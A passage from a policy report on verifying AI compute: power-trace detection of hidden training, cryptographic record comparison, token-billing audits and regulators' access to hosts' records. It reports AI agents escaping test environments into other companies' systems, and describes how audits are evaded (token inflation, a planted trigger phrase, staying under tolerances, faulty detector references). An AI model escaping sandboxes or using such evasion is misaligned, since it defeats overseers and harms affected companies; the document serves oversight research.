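Kimpson's experiment, mentioned earlier, used real hardware, but on a very small scale. He clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The model on the GPU had 168 million weights. Llama 3.1 405B has about 2,400 times as many.

His detector learns only what permitted work looks like. It examines current in overlapping five-second readings and raises an alarm when at least three of five consecutive readings look unfamiliar.

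On the day he reserved for testing, Kimpson hid training episodes lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes among ordinary requests. The detector caught all 188 episodes he scored, typically within 3 seconds. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of individual readings while the chip was generating answers and 0.1% while it was idle. The single false alarm reported earlier occurred while the chip was idle.

The false-alarm rate is less certain for a busy chip. No false alarm occurred in the test day's 28 minutes of permitted work on requests, but so short a test is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 an hour. A usable system would need much longer tests and some way to combine readings from many chips.

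The detection rates should also be read with caution. Kimpson measured most of the disguises on data he had used while developing the method, and only the results for hidden episodes and false alarms come from the separate test day. None of his disguises adapted to the detector. His recordings also don't include the disguise that was hardest to detect in two earlier studies, where detection rates sometimes fell to between 43% and 88%.

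The method depends heavily on the reference recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle period, so the verifier would at least have noticed the mistake. In another test he put the reference together badly, and the detector missed all 188 episodes without raising any alarm, so a lack of alarms doesn't prove that nothing happened. The verifier can test the detector by running known training. The working detector flagged all of this training and the faulty one flagged 0.17%. However, an obvious example of training won't expose every fault.

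The verifier should also record the reference over several days. With a reference from a single day, the detector flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

An alarm means only that the chip did something outside its declaration. The detector raised an alarm almost constantly during non-AI work that Kimpson had left out of the reference. The verifier would still have to ask the developer what was running and compare the answer with the job log. The measurement gives the exact times at which the declared job and the chip's behaviour disagree, which paper records can't provide. It doesn't show which model the chip was training or how many operations it performed. Kimpson cites his work with Baker and Graham, which found that power readings limit hidden compute much more tightly once the verifier can re-run the declared jobs.

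The method requires less access to the developer's secrets than re-running its work does, but more access to its machines. The verifier has to own the sensor, and the operator must be unable to touch it. Somebody also has to be present when the reference recordings are made, to make sure the chip is doing only permitted work. Kimpson tested one sensor on one chip and didn't try to cover several chips with a single sensor. Baker and colleagues expect that precise monitoring could require one device for every chip, and perhaps changes to the servers to make room. A meter for each rack would be cheaper and easier to install, but its larger margin of error would make it easier to hide a run.

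## Comparing private records without disclosing them

Most of the checks described so far require somebody to see records that a company would rather keep private. Re-running a training job exposes the developer's code and data, and adding up a customer's rentals exposes the providers' customer lists. Cryptographers have developed ways to compare such records while revealing little except the result. Organisations have used some of these methods on stock orders and tax records, but apparently nobody has used them to check AI compute or weight transfers.

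### What a total or a date gives away

A developer wants to protect its model's design, training data and release plans, and a hosting provider wants to protect its prices, spare capacity and other customers' data. A government may not want a rival to know how many chips its armed forces use or where those chips are.

Even a bare total of rented hours would let a competitor estimate what a developer spent, and a total in FLOP would let it guess the size of the model. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per weight (D ≈ 20 × P), which turns the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D into C ≈ 120 × P². For the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of Llama 3.1 405B, this gives about 560 billion weights. That is almost 40% too high, because Meta used more tokens per weight, but a competitor would still know roughly how large the model is.

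Dates and totals are sensitive too. If a developer stops using thousands of chips in May, it may be about to release a model. And if a provider's customers can see the total hours it sold, they can work out how much capacity is idle and bargain for a lower price.

Removing names and adding up the figures doesn't guarantee privacy. *Prime Match* (Polychroniadou, Asharov and colleagues, 2023) describes how J.P. Morgan used to send clients a list of stocks it wanted to trade, based partly on other clients' past orders. The list was anonymous, but clients feared that it would reveal what they planned to trade next, and some asked the bank to leave their trades out. The bank tried grouping stocks into broad categories and trimming the volumes, but this still didn't guarantee privacy, and it made suitable trades harder to find. Published compute totals would probably be even easier to trace to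 individual developers, because so few of them rent very large clusters.

The table lists five ways to limit disclosure, from the least to the most technically complex.

| Method | What each party supplies | What the verifier learns | What else can leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor bound to secrecy | Complete records | The auditor's finding | Everything, if the auditor's staff or computers fail to protect it | Staff time |
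| Exchange of hashes | A hash of each entry | Which entries agree exactly | Any entry that someone can guess | Very little |
| Private set intersection, which finds the entries that two lists share | An encrypted list | The shared entries | The length of each list | Extra computing, and missed matches if records are inexact |
| Secure multiparty computation, in which several organisations calculate with hidden numbers | Each number, split into random-looking pieces | The result of an agreed calculation | Everything, if the organisations pool their pieces | Independent operators and heavy network traffic |
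| Zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true | A fixed but hidden version of the data | Whether the statement is true | Whatever the statement implies | Small for a sum, enormous for a training run |

The simplest method is to have an accounting firm or public agency read both sets of records, reconcile them, and report only its conclusion. This method works best for messy records because a person can ask what an odd entry means, but it leaves one organisation holding both parties' confidential information.

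Estonia's tax authority ran into this objection in 2013. The country was losing over €220 million a year in unpaid VAT, and the government wanted companies to report their sales to and purchases from any partner with whom they traded more than €1,000 a month. The Estonian Traders Association feared that a tax official could copy the database and use it in a later business career, according to *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System* by Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues. The president blocked the law, partly because it would put so many business secrets in one place. Two rival governments would have even more trouble finding an auditor they both trusted.

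### Hashes of entries that someone can guess

Two parties can compare their logs without a central database by hashing every entry and exchanging the hashes. Sharing a hash of a confidential model's weights is safe, because nobody can guess 405 billion numbers. But if the model is public, anyone can recognise it by hashing the public files and finding a match.

An invoice is much easier to guess. If it gives a whole number of accelerator-hours below 100 million, a computer that calculates 10 million hashes a second can try every possibility in ten seconds.

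The usual defence against guessing entries from their hashes is a salt, a random number that a party adds to an entry before hashing it. But the two parties' hashes match only if both use the same salt, and each can then guess the other's entries as easily as without a salt. A shared salt still protects the records from a verifier or anyone else who doesn't know it. That may be enough for a provider and its own customer, who each already know most of what the other's records contain, but it isn't enough for two competing providers.

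Hashing also requires the entries to be identical, so a one-second difference between clocks can prevent a match. Rounding the timestamps reduces these failures but doesn't eliminate them. If the clocks differ by two seconds and both parties round to the nearest minute, about one timestamp in 30 will round to different minutes, and an entry with a start time and an end time will fail to match about 6.6% of the time. A log of 10,000 honestly recorded entries would then produce roughly 660 false mismatches. It is safer to match entries on a shared reservation number, then compare the times and quantities using a method that tolerates small differences.

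### Finding the entries on both lists

Private set intersection prevents the guessing, at least by parties who follow the rules. He, Flynn and colleagues (2017), in *Composing Differential Privacy and Secure Computation*, describe a basic version. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets somebody do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Suppose the provider's log contains reservations 3 and 5, and the developer's contains 5 and 7:

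1. The provider writes a formula that equals zero only for its own entries: p(x) = (x − 3)(x − 5) = x² − 8x + 15.
2. It encrypts the numbers 1, −8 and 15 and sends them to the developer.
3. For each of its own entries b, the developer calculates r × p(b) + b in encrypted form, with a new random number r each time, and returns the results.
4. The provider decrypts them. For reservation 5, p(5) is zero, so the result is 5, which is on the provider's list. For reservation 7, the result is 8r + 7, which looks random.

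The provider now knows that both logs contain reservation 5 and that the developer's log has one other entry, which the provider can't identify. It also knows that the developer hasn't listed reservation 3, which is what a verifier looking for omitted rentals needs to know. If the parties ran the procedure in the other direction, the developer would learn of the omission instead of the provider and might not report it.

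The basic version is slow for long lists. Two lists of 10,000 entries would need about 100 million operations on encrypted values. A faster version needs roughly 22,000, ignoring constant factors. Both versions assume that the parties follow the procedure honestly, but a dishonest developer could add thousands of made-up reservation numbers to its list, hoping to match the provider's.

Inexact records remain a problem. He and colleagues took about 300,000 taxi pickups from one day and made a second list by shifting every location slightly. In their tests, ordinary private set intersection found only about 10% of the true matches. Adding every acceptable variation to one list would have fixed this, but each pickup had more than 3 million variations. Securely comparing every pair would have taken 90 billion comparisons.

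They sorted the pickups by hour and map square, then compared only those in the same or neighbouring squares. The number of pickups in a square could reveal whether a particular record was there, so each party also added dummy entries. At the strictest privacy setting they tested, this method still found every match, with about a tenth as many comparisons for one day of data and less than a hundredth as many for 16 days. A compute verifier could sort allocations by machine and day in the same way, so small clock differences would no longer matter.

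### Calculating with numbers that nobody can read

A verifier may need to know only the difference between two totals, not the totals themselves. In the earlier reconciliation, the provider billed 12.0 million accelerator-hours and the developer declared 9.0 million. With secure multiparty computation, each company splits its total, in millions, into three pieces and sends one to each of three servers run by different organisations. The first two pieces are random, and the company chooses the third so that the last two digits of the sum give its total.

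| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Last two digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billed hours (million) | 71 | 58 | 83 | 12 |
| Declared hours (million) | 20 | 64 | 25 | 09 |
| Difference | 51 | 94 | 58 | 03 |

Each server subtracts one piece from the other. Server B gets −6, which becomes 94 because the servers keep only two digits. When they publish their results, everyone can see that 3 million hours are unexplained, but no server has received the 12 or the 9. Real systems use far larger numbers. Subtraction is quick because each server does it alone. Checking whether the difference exceeds a tolerance without revealing the difference takes most of the time, because the servers have to exchange many messages.

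Bogdanov and colleagues built such a system for the Estonian tax authority after the president blocked the law. The tax authority, the Traders Association and a government registry would each run a server. The servers would add up what each company said it had sold to each partner and compare this with what the partner said it had bought. If the reported purchases exceeded the reported sales, the system would flag the buyer. It would also flag companies whose listed invoices came to much less than their declared total sales. Tax officials would see only the risk scores.

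Developers with no special training in cryptography built the prototype in three and a half person-months. Bogdanov and colleagues estimated from tests on generated data that it could process a month of Estonian VAT records (50 million transactions from 80,000 companies) in ten days on about €20,000 of hardware. The tax authority normally processed VAT returns in three days. A compute verifier would probably have far fewer entries to compare, so speed would be less of an obstacle.

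The authority's risk analysts worried instead about having to share their methods for spotting fraud, because every organisation running a server has to know what the servers calculate. The same worry applies to compute. If an association of AI developers ran one of the servers, its members might learn exactly how large a discrepancy the check allows and keep hidden work just below that limit.

Estonia didn't adopt the system. The president accepted a revised law that gave companies more time to prepare, and the authority continued with an unencrypted database. Researchers later used the same software on real government data. According to *Students and Taxes* (2016), they linked ten million tax records with half a million education records in 2015 to study whether students who worked took longer to graduate. Cybernetica, which developed the software, also designed a system for the EU's statistics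 office and tested a small prototype, but the office has not yet deployed it.

J.P. Morgan has used Prime Match since September 2021 to match clients who want to buy a stock with clients who want to sell it. Each client's web browser encrypts its orders, and the system finds the smaller of the two quantities, which is how much the clients can trade with each other. If there is no match, neither the bank nor the other client learns the quantity. The bank runs the system every half hour. In tests on ordinary computers, it handled about ten stocks a second, so 10,000 took roughly 18 minutes.

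That would be fast enough to compare compute allocations once a quarter. But Prime Match is secure against cheating clients only if the bank follows the procedure. Polychroniadou and colleagues consider this reasonable because the bank is heavily regulated and has a reputation to lose, but a government might not trust a rival's server for those reasons. Another difference is that a developer may gain from entering a false total, whereas a client that enters a false order risks a trade it doesn't want.

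### Three providers and one total

Suppose a developer rents from three competing providers, and a regulator wants to check the total without learning each provider's share. The providers can use commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A commitment fixes a number without revealing it, and the party that made it can open it later. One common kind has the form:

commitment = g^v × h^r

Here v is the hidden number, r is a random number, and g and h are public numbers that everyone uses. After multiplying, everyone divides by the same fixed number and keeps only the remainder. Multiplying two commitments adds their exponents, so the product is a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers.

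The example below uses g = 2 and h = 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 47.

| Provider | Hours rented (million), v | Random number, r | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| B | 3 | 10 | 42 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| **Combined** | **12** | **19** | **32** |

Each provider sends its commitment to the regulator and its random number to the developer. The regulator multiplies 16 × 42 × 9 to get 6,048, which leaves a remainder of 32. The developer declares a total of 12 million hours and gives the sum of the random numbers, 19. The regulator then calculates 2^12 × 3^19, which also leaves a remainder of 32, so the declared total agrees with the three providers' commitments.

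With a number as small as 47, a developer that wanted to declare 9 million hours could quickly find a false random number that fit. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent kind of arithmetic, which makes finding one practically impossible.

The developer may want to hide even the total and show only that it is no more than, say, 20 million hours. The regulator can convert the combined commitment into a commitment to 20 − 12 = 8, and the developer must then prove that this hidden number isn't negative. It writes 8 in binary as 1000, commits to each digit, and proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the committed number. In this arithmetic, a negative number would become a huge one that needs more than the permitted number of digits. Prime Match uses similar digit-by-digit proofs to check the quantities that clients enter.

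Each provider should prove that the number of hours it commits to isn't negative, because a dishonest provider could use a negative number to cancel out another provider's hours. If the developer has only two providers and the total becomes public, each provider can subtract its own share and learn the other's. If the providers rent out different chips, they should commit to peak operations instead of hours.

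### Proving how a model was trained

The threshold proof is a small zero-knowledge proof. In principle, a developer could use the same idea to prove that it trained a model exactly as it declared, without revealing the weights, the data or the design.

In practice, these methods have been too slow and expensive. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that can add as much as 15 minutes to the time a model with 13 billion weights takes to produce one token. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving a training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000.

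Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that this cost comes from the way existing systems work and isn't inevitable. Their proposal, published in June 2026, avoids proving every calculation:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, the data and the starting weights.
2. During training, the chips hash selected intermediate results at every step. A device that the auditor owns separately hashes the traffic between servers.
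3. The auditor picks a step, and the developer repeats it from saved weights.
4. The developer proves that the repeated step agrees with all the hashes. The proof checks a random sample of the arithmetic.

The auditor learns whether the step passed, and could also learn whether the run had stayed below a compute threshold. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the method would add about 2–10% to the cost of training, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips repeat calculations exactly, which slowed training of a much smaller model on eight H100s by 1.6–8.2%. The developer would also have to keep recent copies of the weights, and a hundred copies would take up 81 terabytes.

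They estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, but nobody has built the design, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover models that use only some of their weights for each token, reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or traffic between chips in the same server. One common way of dividing a model among chips would lose 64–89% of its network bandwidth until somebody writes special software for it. Given these gaps, 36 months looks optimistic for a method that regulators could use on the newest models.

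Jin and colleagues propose a check that needs less computation, for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model. The provider hashes the model's state at intervals, and attested hardware on the provider's premises recalculates parts of the work that the customer picks at random. Only the result of the check leaves the hardware. This avoids most of the cryptographic computation, but the customer has to trust the hardware.

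### Paying for tokens that only the seller can count

Customers of AI services already have a version of this problem. Many models generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The seller charges for these reasoning tokens but shows the customer only a summary, or nothing, so the customer has no independent count to compare with the bill. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of one request that used 2,624 reasoning tokens.

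*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit that keeps most of the reasoning hidden. The seller converts each token and each block of reasoning into numbers that represent its meaning. It hashes these numbers, then hashes pairs of hashes until only one is left. That last hash commits the seller to the full reasoning. A trusted auditor samples some of the tokens, checks that they belong to the committed reasoning, and tests whether their meaning fits the surrounding reasoning and the final answer. In tests, the audit caught up to 94.7% of inflated bills, but only 40.1% when the seller had forged 10% of the tokens.

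A year later, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ways around it in *Token Inflation*. The seller can repeat genuine reasoning, since a copied block fits the answer as well as the original. Repeatedly appending the whole chain inflated the token count by an average of 1,469% without detection, which would turn a $100 charge into $1,569. If an auditor rejects duplicate hashes, the seller can add a few tokens to each copy to change its hash, which still allowed 687% inflation.

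Hoque and colleagues also defeated two other kinds of audit. The first uses a model trained on data from the seller to predict how much reasoning a request should have needed. They raised its predictions by 247% by planting a trigger phrase in that data. The second checks for overcharging across many requests when customers can read the reasoning but can't be sure how the seller divided it into tokens. A seller could add 10,000 tokens to every tenth request and take 41 off each of the others, overcharging by 51% in total. This wouldn't trigger an alarm because the small undercharges would hide the large overcharges.

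These attacks worked because the seller controlled the evidence. The hash in CoIn proves that the seller chose a particular chain of reasoning before the audit, but not that the model produced it. Choosing the test after the seller has committed cut the share of fabricated blocks that passed from 73% to at most 28%. Protected hardware could count tokens and sign a receipt, but a seller could feed it padded reasoning and still get a valid receipt. Hoque and colleagues conclude that the count has to be tied to the computation itself, for example by having a third party repeat the work. They tested only three audit methods, so a better one may exist.

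Newer proposals try to connect records to the actual computation. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes an audit that uses cryptographic proofs to check a sample of requests while keeping the model confidential, and reports little overhead. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes pairing every request that a provider accepts with exactly one receipt, then recalculating the bill from usage tied to the computation. The pairing would reveal missing or duplicate charges, and the tie to the computation is meant to stop the provider from inventing usage.

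### Opening the records that don't match

Cryptography can prove that committed entries agree with one another, but the verifier needs other evidence that the entries are true and that none is missing. If a developer rents compute from four providers and one never sends a commitment, the total from the other three will still match a declaration that omits the fourth. A provider and a developer can also agree on a false number, commit to it and pass every test. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recognise that a developer could produce consistent hashes for a training run that never happened, so their design includes a device that the auditor owns.

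A mismatch also tends to lead to the disclosure of private records. In the 12.0 million-hour example, the verifier couldn't attribute 0.3 million hours to late billing without seeing the previous quarter's invoice and allocation log. The Estonian design would have let tax officials obtain the detailed records of flagged companies. Under CoIn, a customer can ask a seller that fails the audit to justify its charges by disclosing the original reasoning.

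The verifier can at least limit how many log entries it sees. If a provider has hashed its log into a Merkle tree, as in CoIn, it can reveal one entry out of a million and use about 20 extra hashes to prove that the entry belongs to the log. Each entry needs its own secret salt, or the verifier could guess the contents of a neighbouring entry and check the guess against its hash.

Committing early also guards against what firms did in Ecuador, where they offset newly discovered revenue by reporting extra costs. If a developer has to commit to its full job log before it learns of any gap, the verifier will notice any experiments it adds later. This takes only ordinary hashing, so a verifier could require it now, even if a human auditor does the rest of the comparison.

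The verifier may have to open every honest entry that fails to match, so the parties' privacy depends largely on the quality of their records. Shared reservation numbers and synchronised clocks would probably protect more secrets than a more advanced proof, because they would reduce the number of these mismatches.

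## Who can demand records from both sides

Even the most private of these methods needs the hosting provider to take part. Laws on advanced AI mostly impose duties on the developer, so a regulator can often demand the developer's records but can only ask for the hosting provider's. The table lists the main rules as of late 2026. BIS is the US export-control agency.

| Rules | Who must keep what | Who may see it | Can the regulator routinely demand the hosting provider's records? | Maximum penalty |
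|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer: training compute, training time, energy use | AI Office and national authorities | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US export controls | Parties to a controlled chip sale: contracts, invoices, shipping papers | BIS | Yes for the chips it bought, but generally not for its customers' use of them | Civil: $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the transaction's value. Criminal: $1 million and 20 years in prison |
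| California's SB 53 | Large developer: complete versions of the safety documents it publishes with redactions | The public sees the redacted versions, and a state office receives incident reports | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developer: safety framework and incident reports | The public and a state office | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

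Regulators may have other ways to get the hosting provider's records. A prosecutor or state attorney general who has opened an investigation can usually subpoena other companies. But investigations normally start with a suspicion, and a verifier compares records partly to find discrepancies that nobody suspects yet.

### What the EU can ask a developer

The AI Act calls the developer of a model its "provider", so its rules for "providers" of general-purpose models don't cover a cloud company that only hosts one. Under *Article 53*, as reproduced by AI Act Documents, the developer must keep technical documentation up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI, from the same source, lists what the documentation must contain, including the figures in the table. It doesn't require accelerator-hours or the names of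 hosting companies. The developer must say how it distributes the model, but doesn't have to list everyone who received the weights.

The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP or the developer learns that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets this threshold.

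Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer can be said to know its model will pass the threshold when it commits the resources for the main training run, usually between a few days and two weeks before training starts. By then it should know the number and type of chips, the utilisation it expects, and the shortest and longest run it plans. A developer renting 10,000 H100s for 90 days could hardly claim not to know, because even at 20% utilisation, two-thirds of those chip-hours would take a model past the threshold.

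A notice at that stage would help a verifier because the developer would have to write it before knowing how the records will differ. The verifier could compare the planned number of chips with the hosting provider's reservation, then ask about any later change. But Erben and colleagues only recommend this timing, and it works less well for developers that update a model continuously rather than committing to a single large run.

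*Article 91* lets the European Commission request any information beyond the standard documentation that it needs to assess whether the developer has complied. That should cover the developer's copies of contracts, invoices and usage reports. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

However, the article names only the provider of "the general-purpose AI model concerned". On that wording, the Commission can't use the article to send a blank confirmation form to the developer's cloud company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop models, but Amazon's obligations for its own model wouldn't require it to disclose what another developer rented.

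The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives the Commission a broader power. The Commission can demand information from other businesses that may reasonably know about a suspected infringement by a very large platform. A similar provision in the AI Act would let it question a hosting provider when it suspected an infringement, but routine comparisons of both parties' records would require different wording.

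### Access to a model on somebody else's machines

If the information obtained under Article 91 isn't enough, *Article 92* (European Commission) lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details and took effect on 10 August, according to AI Act Documents' *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access may include the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can cover every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and more.

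This power comes close to reaching the hosting provider's records, but the demand still goes to the developer. With a model on Amazon's Bedrock, the Commission could order the developer to provide access that only Amazon can grant. The regulation requires the developer to ensure that technical "or other constraints" don't materially obstruct the evaluation, which gives developers a reason to negotiate access with their hosts in advance. It is less clear what happens if the host refuses. The power also concerns the machines that host the model, which may be far from the cluster that trained it.

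The Commission may tell the developer to switch off logging that would track the evaluation. This protects the evaluators' methods but leaves a gap in the logs used for any later reconciliation. The Commission should therefore keep its own record of when it used the machines and how many accelerator-hours it used. Otherwise, a developer could attribute unexplained work to an evaluation.

A hosting provider can still volunteer its records to the European Commission, but in proceedings that may end in a fine, it thereby agrees that the accused developer may gain access to them. The developer itself normally sees versions without business secrets. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can usually read the full documents but may not pass anything on. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them. These rules are sensible safeguards for a developer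 that has to defend itself, but they might deter a small host that does not want its largest customer to know it helped.

### What the EU has asked for so far

The European Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and uses formal powers if those fail. It can then fine developers or require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can order temporary measures before it opens formal proceedings.

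The European Commission sent its first formal requests under the EU AI Act in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of questions. One covered model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. Neither group, as described, involved checking compute totals against a host's bills.

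In November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Even honest reports from one party can therefore be incomplete, and the companies whose systems the agents entered may hold better records than the developer.

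Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the answers.

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* allows fines for misleading answers as well as breaches of the main rules, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million for a false compute figure. But if the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected fine is at most €30 million. Access to the hosting provider's records could raise that chance, and so deter false reports more than a higher maximum fine would.

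### Data centres outside Europe

About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so a power over hosting providers would still have to work abroad. For billing records, though, the company that controls the records matters more than the location of the data centre. Microsoft sells cloud services throughout the EU and could produce an invoice for a cluster in Texas from an office in Dublin. An EU law could make providing such records a condition of doing business in Europe. It would have much less power over a small American host with no European customers, even if a developer trained a model there and then sold it in the EU.

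The developer is easier to reach. If it offers its model in the EU, the AI Act applies wherever it trained the model, and a foreign developer can answer through a representative. The Commission can therefore demand a foreign developer's copy of a bill without cooperation from the country where the chips are, but it can't be sure that the copy is complete.

### US rules follow the chips

American export rules come closer to requiring records from both sides, but for chip sales rather than compute use. Companies under US jurisdiction that take part in a controlled sale must keep the paperwork for five years, so the seller's invoice and shipping documents can be compared with the buyer's.

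Avellar and Grunewald point out that these record-keeping rules don't generally require inventory logs. BIS can learn from licence applications and export filings how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many it has now. The exception is a Data Center Validated End User, an operator BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled chips. It must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. If exporters' filings showed that such an operator had received 20,000 chips and its log listed 19,400, BIS could ask what had happened to the other 600.

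US law also applies to foreign companies that resell the chips. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but a criminal case requires an indictment and usually an extradition. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that BIS could trace chips through a foreign company's books without help from that company's government.

The rules are much less detailed about who uses the chips once they are installed. Heim and Egan (2023) told BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that Chinese companies could legally rent computing power that they weren't allowed to buy as hardware. That gap was still open in July 2026, although BIS could narrow it through conditions on chip export licences. Americans may also need a licence to help train a model if they know it will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organisation based in a country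 under a US arms embargo. Neither measure gives BIS a regular account of what each cloud customer used.

Two bills could change part of this. The Remote Access Security Act, which Congress was still considering in July 2026, would let BIS regulate remote use of advanced chips when it poses a risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS would then have to write the rules, including any duty on cloud companies to keep or submit usage records. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. That would provide a check on an operator's inventory but not on its customers' workloads. Either bill will have to be reintroduced if it hasn't passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

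In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, that would have required a licence to export the weights of certain unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Applications would have given BIS a record of the sender and recipient before the files moved, so it could have asked both about the transfer. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule.

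Reading more records would also take more people. The administration requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year, and Avellar and Grunewald think even this wouldn't fully close the gap in its resources. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, but no such system exists yet.

### State laws and auditors

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights, and must keep the unredacted version for five years if they redact anything. The law doesn't require them to publish accelerator-hours or the names of their hosts, although its threshold depends on compute. A developer could claim to have stopped at 9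 × 10^25 operations, which would exempt it, and the law provides no routine way to test that claim.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered both developers and the operators of large clusters. It would have required developers to hire independent auditors every year and operators to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a covered model. Operators would also have had to keep records of these checks for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53 left out the duties on cluster operators, and New York's RAISE Act is also a law about developers.

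California's 2026 law on AI auditors and the audits in Illinois's SB 315 raise the question of whether a developer's auditor can see the host's records. The developer's duty to cooperate with its auditor doesn't bind the host. The auditor can read the developer's copies of the bills and ask the developer to authorise a confirmation request to the host. If the host ignores the request, the auditor needs either a law that covers the host or a contract that requires it to reply.

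A legislature could pressure hosts to confirm developers' compute figures without regulating the hosts. The state could assume that a model is above the threshold until the host confirms the developer's figure. Developers would then have a strong reason to choose hosts that confirm figures.

### Writing access into the contract

A developer and its host can agree by contract to let a named verifier send confirmation requests directly to the host and see the host's records of weight transfers and deletions. These rights should outlast the contract, because the verifier may have questions after the developer has moved its work elsewhere.

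The developer's consent matters because hosts promise to keep customers' information confidential, and the US Stored Communications Act generally stops them from giving customer records to American government agencies without legal process or the customer's consent. The developer can remove these obstacles by consenting in advance. That consent should also cover follow-up questions, or the developer could block an inquiry once the verifier finds something.

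European banks already buy cloud services on terms like these. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers banks' contracts with technology suppliers. For critical or important functions, the contract must give access, inspection and audit rights to the bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator. Financial supervisors can also question the most important suppliers directly, and in November 2025 they designated Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses as such suppliers. The largest hosts would therefore struggle to argue that outside inspection is unworkable. But bank regulators mainly want to know whether a supplier is reliable, and they aren't asking it for records that might contradict its customer's.

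Under a purely voluntary clause, the developer may be the only party with the right to sue a host that gives the verifier an incomplete answer, and a dishonest developer would not want to. The verifier should therefore have its own right to enforce the clause, where the governing law allows that. Even then, the clause wouldn't cover a host that the developer hasn't declared.

The White House accord on AI that several companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so it also gives no outsider an enforceable right to a host's records. Talks between the United States and China do not create such a right either, unless they lead to an agreement that obliges each government to produce its companies' records.

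It would be better if the law required every developer above a certain size to include the clause in its contracts with hosts. The legal duty would then fall on the developer, which is usually within the regulator's jurisdiction, and the contract would extend that duty to a host in another country. This seems the most practical answer to the EU's problem with foreign data centres. A foreign government could still forbid its companies to reply, and a developer that owns its cluster would have no host to sign the clause with.

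### Should access be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsion is that voluntary access depends on the companies a regulator is supposed to check. In May 2026, before the EU's powers applied, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without reaching an agreement on access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A company that withholds access may have a good reason, such as keeping a dangerous model away from more people, but if each company decides for itself, the regulator can't tell whether it is being careful or hiding something.

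Some objections concern fairness and security. CCIA Europe's *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) called for the Commission's draft rules on model evaluations to include stronger rights of defence and better protection for the models. CCIA Europe is a technology trade association, so its members would benefit from limits on the Commission. The security concern is still reasonable, because every additional person with access to weights is a possible source of a leak. It applies much less to requests for billing records, which contain no weights or code.

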